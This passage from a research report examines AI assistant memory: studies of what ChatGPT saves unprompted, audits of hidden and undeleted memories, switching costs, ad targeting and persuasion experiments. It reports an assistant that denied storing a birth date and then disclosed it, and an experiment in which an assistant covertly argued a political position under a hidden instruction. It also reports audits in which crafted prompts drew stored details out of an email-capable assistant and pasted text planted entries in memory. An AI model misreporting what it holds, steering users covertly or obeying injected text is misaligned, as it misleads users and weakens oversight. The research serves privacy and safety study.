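The argument's second premise is that the provider writes the profile, stores it and can read it. Nobody disputes that the big providers store it. It is less obvious that they write it, since most of a profile starts as something the user typed. It is also unclear how much of it users can read, because a settings page that lists memories may leave some out. In 2026, researchers examined the memory entries of more than 800 ChatGPT users and tested what five assistants store, show and delete.

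### Who decides what to save

EU data protection law gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) draws on chat records that 80 regular ChatGPT users, nearly all in Europe or the United States, obtained under this right and then donated. The records show each time ChatGPT used "bio", the tool that writes its saved memories. They contain 2,050 such entries, belonging to 65 of the users.

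To find out who initiated each entry, the team searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget". They found a request in 84 cases, or 4%. ChatGPT saved the other 96% without a request that the search could detect.

The search will have missed some requests. A user who writes "from now on, keep my recipes under 40 minutes" wants the assistant to remember this but uses none of the search terms. The terms given in the paper are also all in English, while 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. Even if the search missed four requests for every one it found, ChatGPT would still have initiated about 80% of the entries.

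A second study produced almost the same figure. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) analysed donated ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It classed 95.36% of 7,051 memory updates as automatic, using a search that covered phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for misspellings.

The two samples probably share no participants. The first team recruited through the survey platform Prolific, and only five of its participants lived outside the US, Germany, Italy, France and Spain. The second recruited through Clickworker in four other countries. The methods are less independent, since both teams searched the same tool's log for similar words.

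OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes the system behind these entries as one that "relied on strong cues", such as an instruction to remember something. In both studies, the cue was rarely an instruction. Dreaming is the background process behind ChatGPT's newer memory summary. OpenAI introduced it in 2025 to supplement saved entries, and in June 2026 began rolling out a memory system built on it. OpenAI says this captures useful context without explicit requests, so users now have even less say in what is saved.

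The change also makes memory harder to study. Researchers could trace each saved entry to the message that prompted it, but a summary built from hundreds of chats has no single source. Zaman and Hoque write that, as far as they know, ChatGPT's data export no longer contains memory entries. If so, nobody can repeat either study on the new system.

### What the entries contain

Most of the content comes from the user. Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the entries as grounded in what users had said, but the figure is the average share of words in an entry that also appeared in the user's messages or in earlier entries. An entry could score highly on this measure and still misrepresent the conversation.

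The team therefore also had a language model judge whether each entry followed from what the user had said. It rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the 9% may have come from uploaded files that the model didn't have access to. Others were guesses, as when one user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana.

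ChatGPT's saved memory was therefore mostly declared data, with some inferences. Users supplied most of the information, but the system selected what to record and how to phrase it, so in that sense the provider writes the profile, even when everything in it is true.

The same study found personal data in 28% of the entries, but this figure is rough. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled the entries, and its labels matched the researchers' on only 74% of a sample of 100. The count is also narrow, because EU law treats any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data, and every entry belongs to someone's account.

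The finding that 52% of entries held psychological information is more reliable, with 93% agreement between the model and the researchers. The information was less intimate than "psychological" suggests, though. Almost three-quarters of these entries recorded desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, and only 14% recorded emotions. Still, some entries were very personal, such as a note that a user feared failure when making major career decisions.

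OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* says the company has trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. This training seems to have failed often. In the logs, Dash and colleagues found information about health, religion, politics or similarly protected subjects in 7% of entries, or roughly 144. Even if all 84 detected requests to remember something had concerned such subjects, about 60 of these entries would still lack a detected request.

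Zaman and Hoque report a much higher figure, with health disclosures in 41% of memory updates. Most of these were details such as age or occupation that can give context to a medical question. But they gave 82% of the updates the lowest risk score, which they reserved for text with no personal health data. That leaves only 18% with health disclosures, so the two results can't both be right, and 18% looks like the safer estimate.

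High-risk material made up 3.6% of both conversations and memory updates, which doesn't support their further claim that memory disproportionately keeps the riskiest health information. Their concern that memory can make a temporary problem look lasting is more convincing. A cough that someone asks about once can become a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". Nadia's knee might be better by spring but still be in the list. OpenAI designed dreaming partly to fix such out-of-date entries, for example by changing a planned trip to a past one after its dates have passed.

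### What users can see

Logs show what a system wrote, but not whether the user can find it. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested this on free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. In June and July 2026 they played two invented people, each with 83 personal details, such as a birth date, an illness or an income, that came up in conversations about everyday tasks. They chose unusual details so that an assistant that later repeated one was probably remembering it rather than guessing.

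They then deleted the chats but left the memory in place. To look for the details, they read the memory page, asked the assistant what it remembered about them, and asked about each detail by name. The table shows how many of the 83 details each method found.

| Assistant | Memory page | "What do you remember about me?" | Asking about each detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 |
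| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 |

Asking the assistant what it remembers, as OpenAI suggests for ChatGPT, was the least informative of the three methods in this test. Asking about each detail works better, but only for someone who already suspects what the assistant has stored. Even then, a denial is weak evidence that the detail isn't stored. Copilot answered that it had no record of one birth date, then gave the date in reply to a differently worded prompt.

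Claude came closest to showing users everything. Anthropic had said that users could see exactly what Claude remembers, but the memory page showed 21 of the 26 details that the three methods together turned up. Anthropic has since moved to topic files, and no comparable test of them exists yet.

The gap between visible and stored memory may be partly temporary. Jarin and colleagues waited 48 hours after each deletion, but OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through its systems. When a user stops ChatGPT from referring to past chats, the company allows itself 30 days to delete what it learned from them. Some of the apparently hidden details could have come from chats that the companies were still deleting. OpenAI was also changing ChatGPT's memory system during those months. The test shows that the memory page was incomplete at the time, but not that the company keeps a permanent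 hidden profile.

OpenAI must be able to read its assistant's memory of users, because it may use remembered information to improve its models if the user's training setting is on, and may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. The audits don't show how often employees look at anyone's profile.

Other people may also end up reading parts of the profile. In a further test, Jarin and colleagues gave Gemini the ability to send email and wrote prompts to draw out stored details. Gemini included the targeted detail in 31.9% of cases, although nobody had mentioned it in the current conversation. Overall, it revealed 59 of the 83 details at least once, including a home address and a miscarriage. Because the prompts were designed to cause disclosure, the results don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

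### Correcting an entry

A user who can see an entry may still want to change it. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) asked 18 regular ChatGPT users in the US about conclusions that the researchers' own AI system, rather than ChatGPT, had drawn from the users' chat histories. The participants rated 215 conclusions, half of which they chose themselves. The system chose the other half because they seemed the most sensitive.

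Participants rated 77% of the conclusions as accurate and were generally more curious than upset. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. They rated their comfort at 3.2 for intrusive conclusions that did not surprise them and 1.7 for those that did. This suggests that showing people their profile earlier might reduce their discomfort, since less of it would surprise them.

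Some conclusions were wrong because the system misinterpreted why participants had entered the text. One participant pasted in the description of a job they were applying for, and the system treated a detail in it as a fact about them. Another complained that something they had mentioned once became "a large core memory".

Pasted text can also get into the memory of commercial assistants. In a second round of their audit, Jarin and colleagues pasted in emails and notes containing phrases such as "remember this", then asked for a routine task such as a summary. The number of stored details rose from 33 to 54 for Copilot, from 26 to 39 for Claude and from 28 to 37 for Gemini. ChatGPT, which had already stored 67, stored only 70, while Replika stored fewer. The researchers used only details about the account holder, but the result suggests that whoever wrote a pasted email could influence the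 profile.

Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted to correct false conclusions, restrict the use of true ones, and have conclusions tied to a single task expire. They also used the messages behind each conclusion to decide what to do about it. Their comfort depended on who received the information, averaging 3.75 for the AI platform, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. Eighteen people who know AI well can't represent users in general, but their requests show that people may want much more than the ability to edit conclusions.

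Current products offer some of this. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users type corrections and mark a source listed under a reply as not relevant. But those sources explain the reply, and they don't necessarily show Nadia which of her messages led to the line about her anxiety. She may have to dispute that line without knowing what it was based on.

### Deleting an entry and knowing it has gone

In the last part of their audit, Jarin and colleagues deleted the saved memories as well as the chats, waited 48 hours and asked about each detail again. Claude revealed the detail in 0.6% of its answers, compared with 10.1% when they had deleted only the chats. ChatGPT's rate fell only from 35.0% to 26.7%, and Copilot's barely changed, from 24.8% to 23.8%. Replika still revealed the detail in 13.4% of its answers. The details ChatGPT repeated included an invented person's bowel disease, drug use and estrangement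 from their parents.

Gemini's rate fell from 10.3% to zero, although its option to delete memories was unavailable and the researchers could only follow the instructions for deleting chats. The passage of time may explain some of the drop, in which case ChatGPT's results might also have looked better after 30 days. The results also varied between rounds. After the round with pasted text, Copilot revealed the detail in 1.9% of answers rather than 23.8%, while Gemini's rate rose to 7.9%. The test used only two invented people, so these percentages can't support a ranking of the companies, but they show that deletion can be incomplete two days later, when most users would assume it had worked.

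An empty memory page doesn't prove that the memory of Nadia's knee is gone, since the page may never have been complete. She could test ChatGPT by asking about her knee, but in an ordinary chat the question might create a new memory of it. A temporary chat with access to existing memories is a better test, because OpenAI says such chats can use memory without adding to it. If ChatGPT mentions the knee, the deletion hasn't worked or hasn't finished. If it doesn't, she still can't be sure, because a different question might bring the knee up.

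### Keeping information out

It may be easier to prevent an entry than to remove one. Dash and colleagues trained models to rewrite a user's question before it reaches the assistant. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on about 36 questions, the researchers judged that roughly nine in ten rewritten versions were as useful as the originals. Rewriting suits a self-contained question better than a long project.

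Providers respond to all these concerns by saying that users are in control, since they can review, correct and delete their memories and switch memory off. These controls exist, and users who never open the settings page are partly responsible for what it lists. But the audits found that users can't review everything or be sure that deleted information is gone. Users may also not realise that there is anything to review. OpenAI says that ChatGPT tells users when it saves a memory, but when Zaman and Hoque tried this, the notice didn't always appear.

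None of these studies tested the off switch, which may work as described. But OpenAI says that turning memory off leaves old chats in place, and that ChatGPT may learn from them again if the user turns memory back on. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork*, Claude users can pause memory, which keeps the stored record but stops Claude from using it, or reset it, which permanently deletes the record, including project memories.

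Switching memory off also means giving up its benefits. Claude's opt-in for sensitive topics is a compromise, because a user can keep memory on and still rule out whole subjects. However, Anthropic decides what counts as sensitive, and Claude decides which of the user's remarks fall under it. Anthropic also says that Claude never stores certain information, such as government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status, and that it tells the user when it declines to store something.

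## Switching costs and lock-in

Nadia may not be able to see her whole profile or be sure that a deleted entry is gone, but she can stop using the assistant and open an account with a rival in a few minutes. The argument's third premise is that she would lose her profile if she switched, and this loss could keep her with a provider she would otherwise leave. Whether it does depends on how much she values the profile, how much of it she can take with her, and how much better the rival is.

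### Why companies pay to win customers

Economists studied this kind of loss long before AI assistants had memories. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) say that a product has switching costs if customers buy it repeatedly and find it costly to change sellers. Large switching costs lock a customer in after the first purchase, although Farrell and Klemperer add that "lock-in is seldom absolute".

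When switching is difficult, companies compete hard for new customers with introductory offers and price wars, then earn the money back once those customers are reluctant to leave. Farrell and Klemperer call this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. In the simplest models it does customers no harm overall, because competition forces companies to give up their later profits in advance through lower initial prices. For example, a customer who is overcharged £10 in the second year has already received a £10 discount in the first.

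Farrell and Klemperer think real markets usually do worse than this. Contracts often cover only the present, so a customer can't hold the seller to a fair price later. Companies may spend their expected profits on marketing instead of discounts. They may also concentrate on the customers they already have and compete less for each other's. On balance, Farrell and Klemperer expect switching costs to raise prices.

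AI assistants may still be at the stage when providers offer bargains to attract users. The big providers offer memory even on free accounts, although they have other reasons to give accounts away. A user who joins now has no guarantee about next year's advertising, usage limits or privacy terms. Anthropic, for example, began training on personal users' chats by default after many of them had joined.

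The later stage is most profitable when a company can treat new and established customers differently. If it has to charge everyone the same price, it can't exploit established customers without putting off new ones. An AI provider may charge everyone on a plan the same amount, but it knows how long each user's record is. It could show Nadia more advertisements than it shows someone who joined yesterday. No provider is known to do this, though few users could tell if one did.

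### One user's data and everyone's data

People often confuse switching costs with network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. A messaging app has strong network effects, because there is little point in using one that none of your friends use. Brcic calls the growing value of memory "Network Effect 2.0", but in Farrell and Klemperer's terms it is a switching cost, because Nadia's assistant suggests better dinners as a result of her own earlier use, whether or not her friends use it too. This makes an assistant easier to leave in one respect, since Nadia can switch alone, whereas to leave a messaging app she would have to persuade her friends to move as well.

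Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, distinguish two ways companies improve their products by learning from customer data. A company can pool many customers' data (across-user learning), as when it trains a shared model on users' chats, or it can learn from one customer's repeated use (within-user learning), as it does with an assistant's memory. Across-user learning may give a big provider a better product, but someone who joins tomorrow benefits from it as much as Nadia does, so only within-user learning gives her something to lose by leaving.

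Moure and colleagues describe a "context flywheel" in which each conversation or uploaded file improves the assistant's results, better results attract more users, and more users supply more data. They argue that big AI companies use this process to keep users by building the assistant into other products, where it can draw on more of the user's data, and by making memory a central feature. Google, for example, has put Gemini into its office software. In August 2025, when Moure and colleagues wrote, OpenAI did not let outside developers read a person's ChatGPT memories, even with that person's consent.

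Having more data doesn't always keep rivals out. Moure and colleagues point to the code editor Cursor, which went from nothing to more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue in 18 months while competing with companies that had more user data. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, likewise find that learning from data doesn't guarantee lasting barriers to competitors. Its sequel, *Data-enabled learning*, adds that the network effects created by such learning are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to cause lock-in. That comparison concerns data pooled across users, so it doesn't show that a user's own record is easy to give up.

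### When it is worth leaving

A simple model shows how these factors combine. Nadia switches when

a > (1 − φ)m + s

where a is how much better the rival is for her, m is the value of her memory, φ is the share of that value she can move, and s is the effort of setting up the new assistant. All the amounts are in pounds over the coming year.

Suppose the memory a user has built up with her AI assistant is worth £8 to her (m), and she values the effort of switching at £2 (s). If she can't move any of the memory to a rival assistant, the share of its value she keeps (φ) is 0, and the rival has to be worth over £10 more to her to justify switching. If she can move three-quarters of the value, φ is 0.75. She then loses £2 of memory, so the rival has to be worth over £4 more. Even if she could move everything, she would still face the £2 of effort.

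φ is a share of value, which may differ from the share of entries Nadia can copy. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) points out that a new model may interpret another model's notes differently. She could therefore copy every entry and still lose some of the benefit.

The same sum limits what Nadia's present provider can take from her. If the two assistants are equally good, the provider could raise the price, add advertisements or use a cheaper model, making its service up to £10 a year worse for her, before she would gain by leaving. If the rival were already better by £3, the provider could take only £7. Raising φ to 0.75 reduces the original £10 to £4, so portability can protect her even if she never uses it.

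*Beyond Provenance* (Chen, Qin and Lin, 2026) shows why a provider may not offer portability voluntarily. In the paper's model, portability brings the provider no extra revenue and makes leaving a better option for users. A rival trying to attract those users would benefit from portability, which may help to explain why some assistants offer tools for importing memory.

Losing a memory costs the user less than its full value, because they start building a new one straight away. If memory is worth £2 a month to Nadia, and the new assistant catches up at a steady rate over eight months, she loses about £8. If it catches up in two months, she loses about £2. The studies of how much history improves answers mostly found that the first few items provided most of the benefit, which suggests that a new assistant would catch up quickly on many tasks. In *MemUse* (2026), only 11 of 29 people leaned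 towards an assistant with memory over one that used a summary. A summary is also easier to move than years of conversation.

Nobody seems to have measured m, but Zou (2026) estimated the value of one thing a provider might take in return. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou asked 1,999 US users of AI assistants to choose between hypothetical plans. Their choices implied that avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46 a month to them, or about $78 a year. If this estimate is roughly right, the £10 in the example would not be enough to keep a typical user who noticed the advertisements and could get an equally good assistant without them. However, people might not really pay what their choices between hypothetical plans imply.

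AI may also reduce the work of moving. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents can handle the whole process of switching between services, and that lock-in based only on this labour "evaporates". In the model, this lowers s. An agent could also raise φ by reading Nadia's old chats and writing notes for the new assistant, but it couldn't copy parts of the profile that her old provider doesn't show her.

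### What companies say about memory

Company statements show that executives think an assistant appeals to users partly because it knows them. Futurism quotes an OpenAI strategy document from the end of 2024, made public through the US government's antitrust case against Google, which describes a planned "super-assistant" that "knows you, understands what you care about". The Decoder's *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions* reports that the assistant was to be a personalised gateway to the internet. According to Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants ChatGPT to remember a user's whole life, including conversations and emails.

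These documents present memory as a benefit to the user. In a December 2025 interview, Altman came closer to describing it as a reason to stay. The interviewer, Alex Kantrowitz, reports in *I Spoke With Sam Altman* that Altman believes people will get to know an AI, invest in it and then stick around. Altman said of businesses that connect their data to OpenAI's systems, "I expect that'll be pretty sticky too." The word "too" suggests he also expects individual users to stay.

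In Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Are Charting a Path to Lock Users in for Life* (2025), Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, and the law scholar Kevin Frazier make the stronger accusation that AI companies are trying to stop users from moving their profiles elsewhere. But the statements they quote are about building memory and lasting relationships, such as Microsoft's aim of "a lasting, meaningful, trusted relationship" with users. A company that expected people to stay because its product was good could say the same. The statements are good evidence that executives expect memory to help keep users, but weak evidence that it does, or that executives have deliberately made leaving difficult.

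### How memory goes out of date

The value of a stored memory also depends on how long it stays true. Chen and colleagues model a person's preference as drifting over time, with its value in each period equal to a fraction ρ of the previous value plus a random change. The correlation between a preference now and k periods ago is then ρ^k. The old preference can explain a share of today's variation equal to the square of this correlation, so a memory k periods old keeps ρ^(2k) of its original value.

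If ρ is 0.9, a memory keeps 0.9¹², or 28%, of its value after six periods. If Nadia stopped using her assistant for that long and nothing updated her profile, its value would fall from £8 to about £2.30, and a rival would need to be better by only £4.30. That is almost the same margin as if she could move three-quarters of a fresh profile.

While Nadia keeps using the assistant, new memories replace outdated ones and her profile stays useful, but drift limits how much older memories add. Suppose that a period is one month, that each month's memories are worth the same when new, and that their values add up. With ρ at 0.9, an endless history would be worth only about 5.3 months of new memories. A rival starting from nothing would reach 72% of that value after six months and 92% after a year. On these assumptions, someone who had used the assistant for ten years would lose little more by switching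 than someone who had used it for two.

The result depends heavily on ρ, which Chen and colleagues do not measure for real users. If ρ were 0.99, a memory would keep 89% of its value after six periods. ρ also varies from one fact to another. A peanut allergy may last a lifetime, while a plan for Saturday's dinner is useless by Sunday. Kirk and colleagues found that general preferences about how an AI should behave can also last.

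Stable facts like these stay useful, but they are also the easiest to take to a new assistant, because the user can write them in a short note. Lasting information that users can't easily put into words is the most likely to keep them from leaving. Nadia's habit of abandoning her meal plan on Thursdays could be an example.

### Whether people stay

Many people don't depend on a single assistant. In Zou's June 2026 survey, weighted to represent US adults who use AI, four in five users had tried a second assistant. About 43% had different main assistants for different kinds of task. ChatGPT was the main assistant overall for 58% of users and Gemini for 25%.

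The other 57% may prefer one assistant for everything or have got used to it, without being locked in. People who mainly used Gemini were the least likely to divide their tasks between assistants (38%, compared with 51% of those who mainly used Claude), yet they also reported the lowest switching costs. This suggests many of them stayed out of habit or because Gemini suited them, rather than because leaving would be hard. Zou, who works at the company Profound, notes that the survey can't separate habit from how well an assistant suits a task.

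Enthusiasts are even more likely to use several assistants. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) recruited people in late 2025, mainly through technology forums. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about their use, 82.4% used at least two assistants and 52.9% at least three. Of the 21 people who had changed their main assistant to Gemini, 18 came from ChatGPT, as did 11 of the 14 who had changed to Claude.

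Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible, because a user can simply open another browser tab. This is a good argument that starting to use another assistant takes little effort. But the new tab doesn't contain the old assistant's memory, and in their survey they didn't ask users what they had lost by moving. They asked 69 paying ChatGPT users how they would respond to a 25% price rise. Of these, 43.5% said they would keep their plan and 20.3% said they would switch to a competitor, while the rest would downgrade or stop using AI tools. Those who would keep paying might be locked in, or might think the service was worth the higher price.

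Using a second assistant makes it easier to leave the first. Suppose Nadia uses two. She has already set up the second, and it has some memory of her. If her main assistant's memory is worth £8 to her and the second's is worth £5, she would lose only £3 by moving. But her history is divided between them, so neither has as complete a memory of her as it could.

App developers can switch models easily when the model's provider doesn't hold their records. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that four popular apps each used a mix of models from different companies. A developer can store users' data itself and send what is needed to whichever model it chooses, so it can change models without losing the app's memory. The app's users could still be locked in to the app.

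Changes in market share are harder to interpret. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reports that consumers were increasingly choosing Gemini, although ChatGPT still had more than a billion monthly users. Some of the decline may come from users leaving for better rivals. But a company can also lose share while keeping all its customers, if enough newcomers choose its competitors. Farrell and Klemperer expect large sellers to lose share this way in some markets with switching costs, because a seller with many locked-in customers has more reason to profit from them than to offer newcomers a low price.

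No study found for this report isolates the effect of memory on whether people switch assistants. The surveys were also done too early to show much about ChatGPT's newer memory system, which OpenAI began rolling out in June 2026. In Awan and colleagues' survey, 19 of 159 responses about desired features were requests for long-term memory across conversations, so some people evidently felt their assistants lacked it. Better memory could make future users more reluctant to leave.

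A provider could test whether memory keeps users from leaving by giving it to a random selection of new users and comparing how many in each group remained a year later. Comparing people who leave memory on with people who turn it off would not settle this, because those who like an assistant may be more willing to let it remember them. To find out whether memory locked users in or just improved the service, the provider could also give some of those with memory an easy way to take it to a rival.

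Until someone runs such a test, the third premise looks weak for a user who mainly wants recipes and can describe her needs in a 100-word note. It may be stronger for people who confide in an assistant. Dorri and Zwick suggest that leaving becomes psychologically difficult when the shared history includes intimate disclosures, ways of coping or relationship struggles. This is untested, but someone who has talked to the same assistant throughout a divorce might not want to explain it all again, even to a better assistant.

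## Steering users through what the assistant knows

As long as Nadia stays with her assistant, whether she is locked in or likes it, the provider can keep using her profile. The argument's fourth premise is that the provider can use it to steer her. The provider could sell a hotel chain the chance to reach her, or have the assistant persuade her of an opinion. The profile could also unintentionally distort the answers she gets, if the assistant gave it more weight than what she had just asked for.

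Companies already sell advertising based on what assistants remember, and they publish rules for it. The evidence for persuasion based on a user's profile has so far come mainly from experiments, most of which tested something simpler than an assistant's memory.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 11 August, they had reached the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). A week later, OpenAI announced an expansion to 31 more European countries, including Germany, France and Spain, in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). According to Zoltan's *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (2026), the total has been 89 countries since 21 October. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of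 $1 billion by the end of August.

The ads appear in a labelled box below the answer, for adults on the Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the US. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says the system always uses the current conversation and the user's general location and language to choose ads. If personalised ads are on, it can also use past chats, memory and the user's reactions to earlier ads. Zoltan says this setting is on by default wherever OpenAI offers it.

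Advertisers receive totals of views and clicks, and OpenAI says they never see chats or memories. The company is therefore selling access to Nadia rather than selling her profile. Often it doesn't need the profile, since a question about walking holidays is enough to prompt a hotel ad. Memory matters when she asks for a dinner recipe and sees an ad for walking boots because of something she said last month.

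A user can turn personalisation off, or leave it on but exclude past chats and memory. Neither setting removes the ads. To remove them, she has to pay for a more expensive plan or accept a free version with fewer messages and no image generation.

In most of Europe, ChatGPT's ads launched without using its memory of users. OpenAI says personalised ads are "not initially available" in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). The UK is not on that list. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which also covers the UK, says the company will ask for consent before personalising ads. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that users who decline will get ads based on the current topic and a few details such as location and device type.

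OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, so Nadia should see none beside her questions about her knee. This rule only covers where ads appear, and the help page contains no similar rule about which memories can be used to choose them. A memory about her knee could therefore, in principle, affect which ads she sees under a question about holidays.

The information used for ads can also include things users never told the assistant. OpenAI may receive details of their purchases from advertisers, and it offers advertisers a tracking pixel, which is code that reports what visitors do on the advertiser's website. When Zoltan's organisation tested US telehealth sites, one such pixel sent OpenAI the full address of a page about erectile dysfunction.

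OpenAI's most important promise about steering is that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It says the ads run on separate systems and that advertisers can't alter a response. Nadia can ignore a labelled ad, but she would have no reason to distrust a hotel that appeared in the answer itself. Zoltan points out that nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the promise is kept. OpenAI could also change the policy, and it says it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. That could mean many things, including some that users would welcome.

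### Advertising at Meta and Google

Meta shows no ads inside Meta AI, but someone who chats there about hiking might later see hiking posts or ads for boots on Facebook or Instagram. Zoltan lists the EU, the UK and South Korea as exceptions to this. Elsewhere, people who use Meta AI can't opt out, according to Reuters' *Meta to use AI chats to personalize content and ads from December* (2025). They can adjust their ad preferences. If they keep WhatsApp out of Meta's shared Accounts Center, their chats with Meta AI on WhatsApp won't affect the other apps.

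Meta says it does not use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and some other subjects to show people ads. The promise doesn't mention the posts people are shown, and it depends on how Meta classifies a conversation. A question about knee pain is clearly about health, but Meta might not classify a question about walking routes with few stairs that way.

Google is more cautious with Gemini. It says it doesn't currently use the chats for ads, and the app shows none. Google does show ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, and can target them using the advertising profile it already has of the user. Zoltan also mentions a job posting, reported on 1 December, for someone to bring ads to the Gemini app. Microsoft's Copilot can use chat history and memories to personalise ads, while Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of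 ads.

At least two of the four big providers already use what their assistants know to shape what people see. It is harder to tell whether this changes what people buy. OpenAI tells marketers that its ads can reach people in moments that "shape decisions", and cites an online shop whose campaigns returned three times their cost over 28 days. But some of those customers might have bought the products anyway, and the figure doesn't separate ads chosen using memory from ads chosen to match the conversation. OpenAI could find out by switching memory-based selection on for a random half of consenting users and comparing the two halves' purchases, but it has published no such comparison.

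In January 2026 the US senator Ed Markey wrote to the heads of seven technology companies to warn that chatbot ads could exploit the emotional connection users form with an assistant. Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026) reports that he also asked OpenAI how it would keep ads away from sensitive conversations.

### Whether knowing someone helps to persuade them

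Two well-known experiments from 2025 seem to give conflicting results on whether personal information makes an AI model more persuasive. In one, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate an issue online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received a few facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With those facts, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds of bringing participants closer to its side than a human opponent who lacked them. Without them, it did about as well as a human.

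Hackenburg and colleagues, writing in *Science*, found that personal data made AI models only slightly more persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 people talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one percentage point to the change in opinion. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, so a conversation that would have moved opinion by 10 points could move it by about 15.

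These results conflict less than they appear to. The 81% estimate from Salvi and colleagues compares a model that has personal data with a human who doesn't, so it combines the effect of the data with any advantage the model has without it. It is also imprecise, with a plausible range of 26% to 161%. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with and without personal data in a far larger sample, so their result is the better guide to how much the data adds. Argyle (2025) likewise found little evidence that tailored messages persuade much better than a single generic one.

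Newer work suggests a provider may not need a profile to persuade users. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements. If most of that ability comes from the model, a company could delete every profile and still keep most of its power to persuade.

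But none of these experiments used anything close to a year of an assistant's memory. Knowing that Nadia is 34 and votes for a particular party may add little to a good argument, but her provider also knows what she worries about after midnight and which suggestions she has turned down. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* found that a condensed profile can help predict what will persuade someone. This suggests that richer data might make persuasion more effective, though nobody has shown that it does in conversation.

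### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to discuss a chosen topic with a chatbot that openly argues a case. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a situation closer to the one people fear from providers. They built their own assistant and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks to become familiar with it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to groups for another eight weeks.

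One group's assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other groups used an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of their members had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month by the equivalent of an estimated 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation. The 1-point estimate is compatible with no effect, but on a broader set of questions the researchers detected a small shift, about a tenth as large as the one from the open conversation.

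The assistant rarely had an opportunity to argue. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users in the hidden-argument group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added app features that encouraged people to talk about the economy. When the argument appeared, it ran to a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Hearing the argument more often didn't seem to make it more persuasive. Users whose earlier chats suggested the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but the effect on them was no larger.

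Some users also sensed that something was wrong. On average, people in the hidden-argument group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company wanting a larger effect would have to argue more often or more forcefully, which would make the practice easier to detect.

This is good evidence against the idea that a provider can quietly change its users' politics with one line of hidden instructions. It is less informative about shopping. Velez and colleagues' assistant had to wait for a conversation where basic income would not seem out of place, but Nadia's assistant has a chance to steer her whenever she asks which hotel, shoes or insurance to choose. She also has weaker views about hotels than about politics, and no reason to suspect an answer she requested.

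The experiment also didn't test the role of profiles. The assistants knew something about their users, because the researchers asked people who already used AI to bring a summary from their usual assistant. But the groups didn't differ in how much the assistant knew or whether it used that knowledge to argue. A profile might have helped the assistant find better openings or choose arguments that suited each person. To measure this, researchers could give two groups the same hidden instruction and let the assistant consult the profile in only one.

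### When history overrides an instruction

A profile can also affect users when nobody is trying to persuade them. Yang uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases where an assistant's picture of a user overrides a current instruction without permission. The term does not refer to being unable to switch providers.

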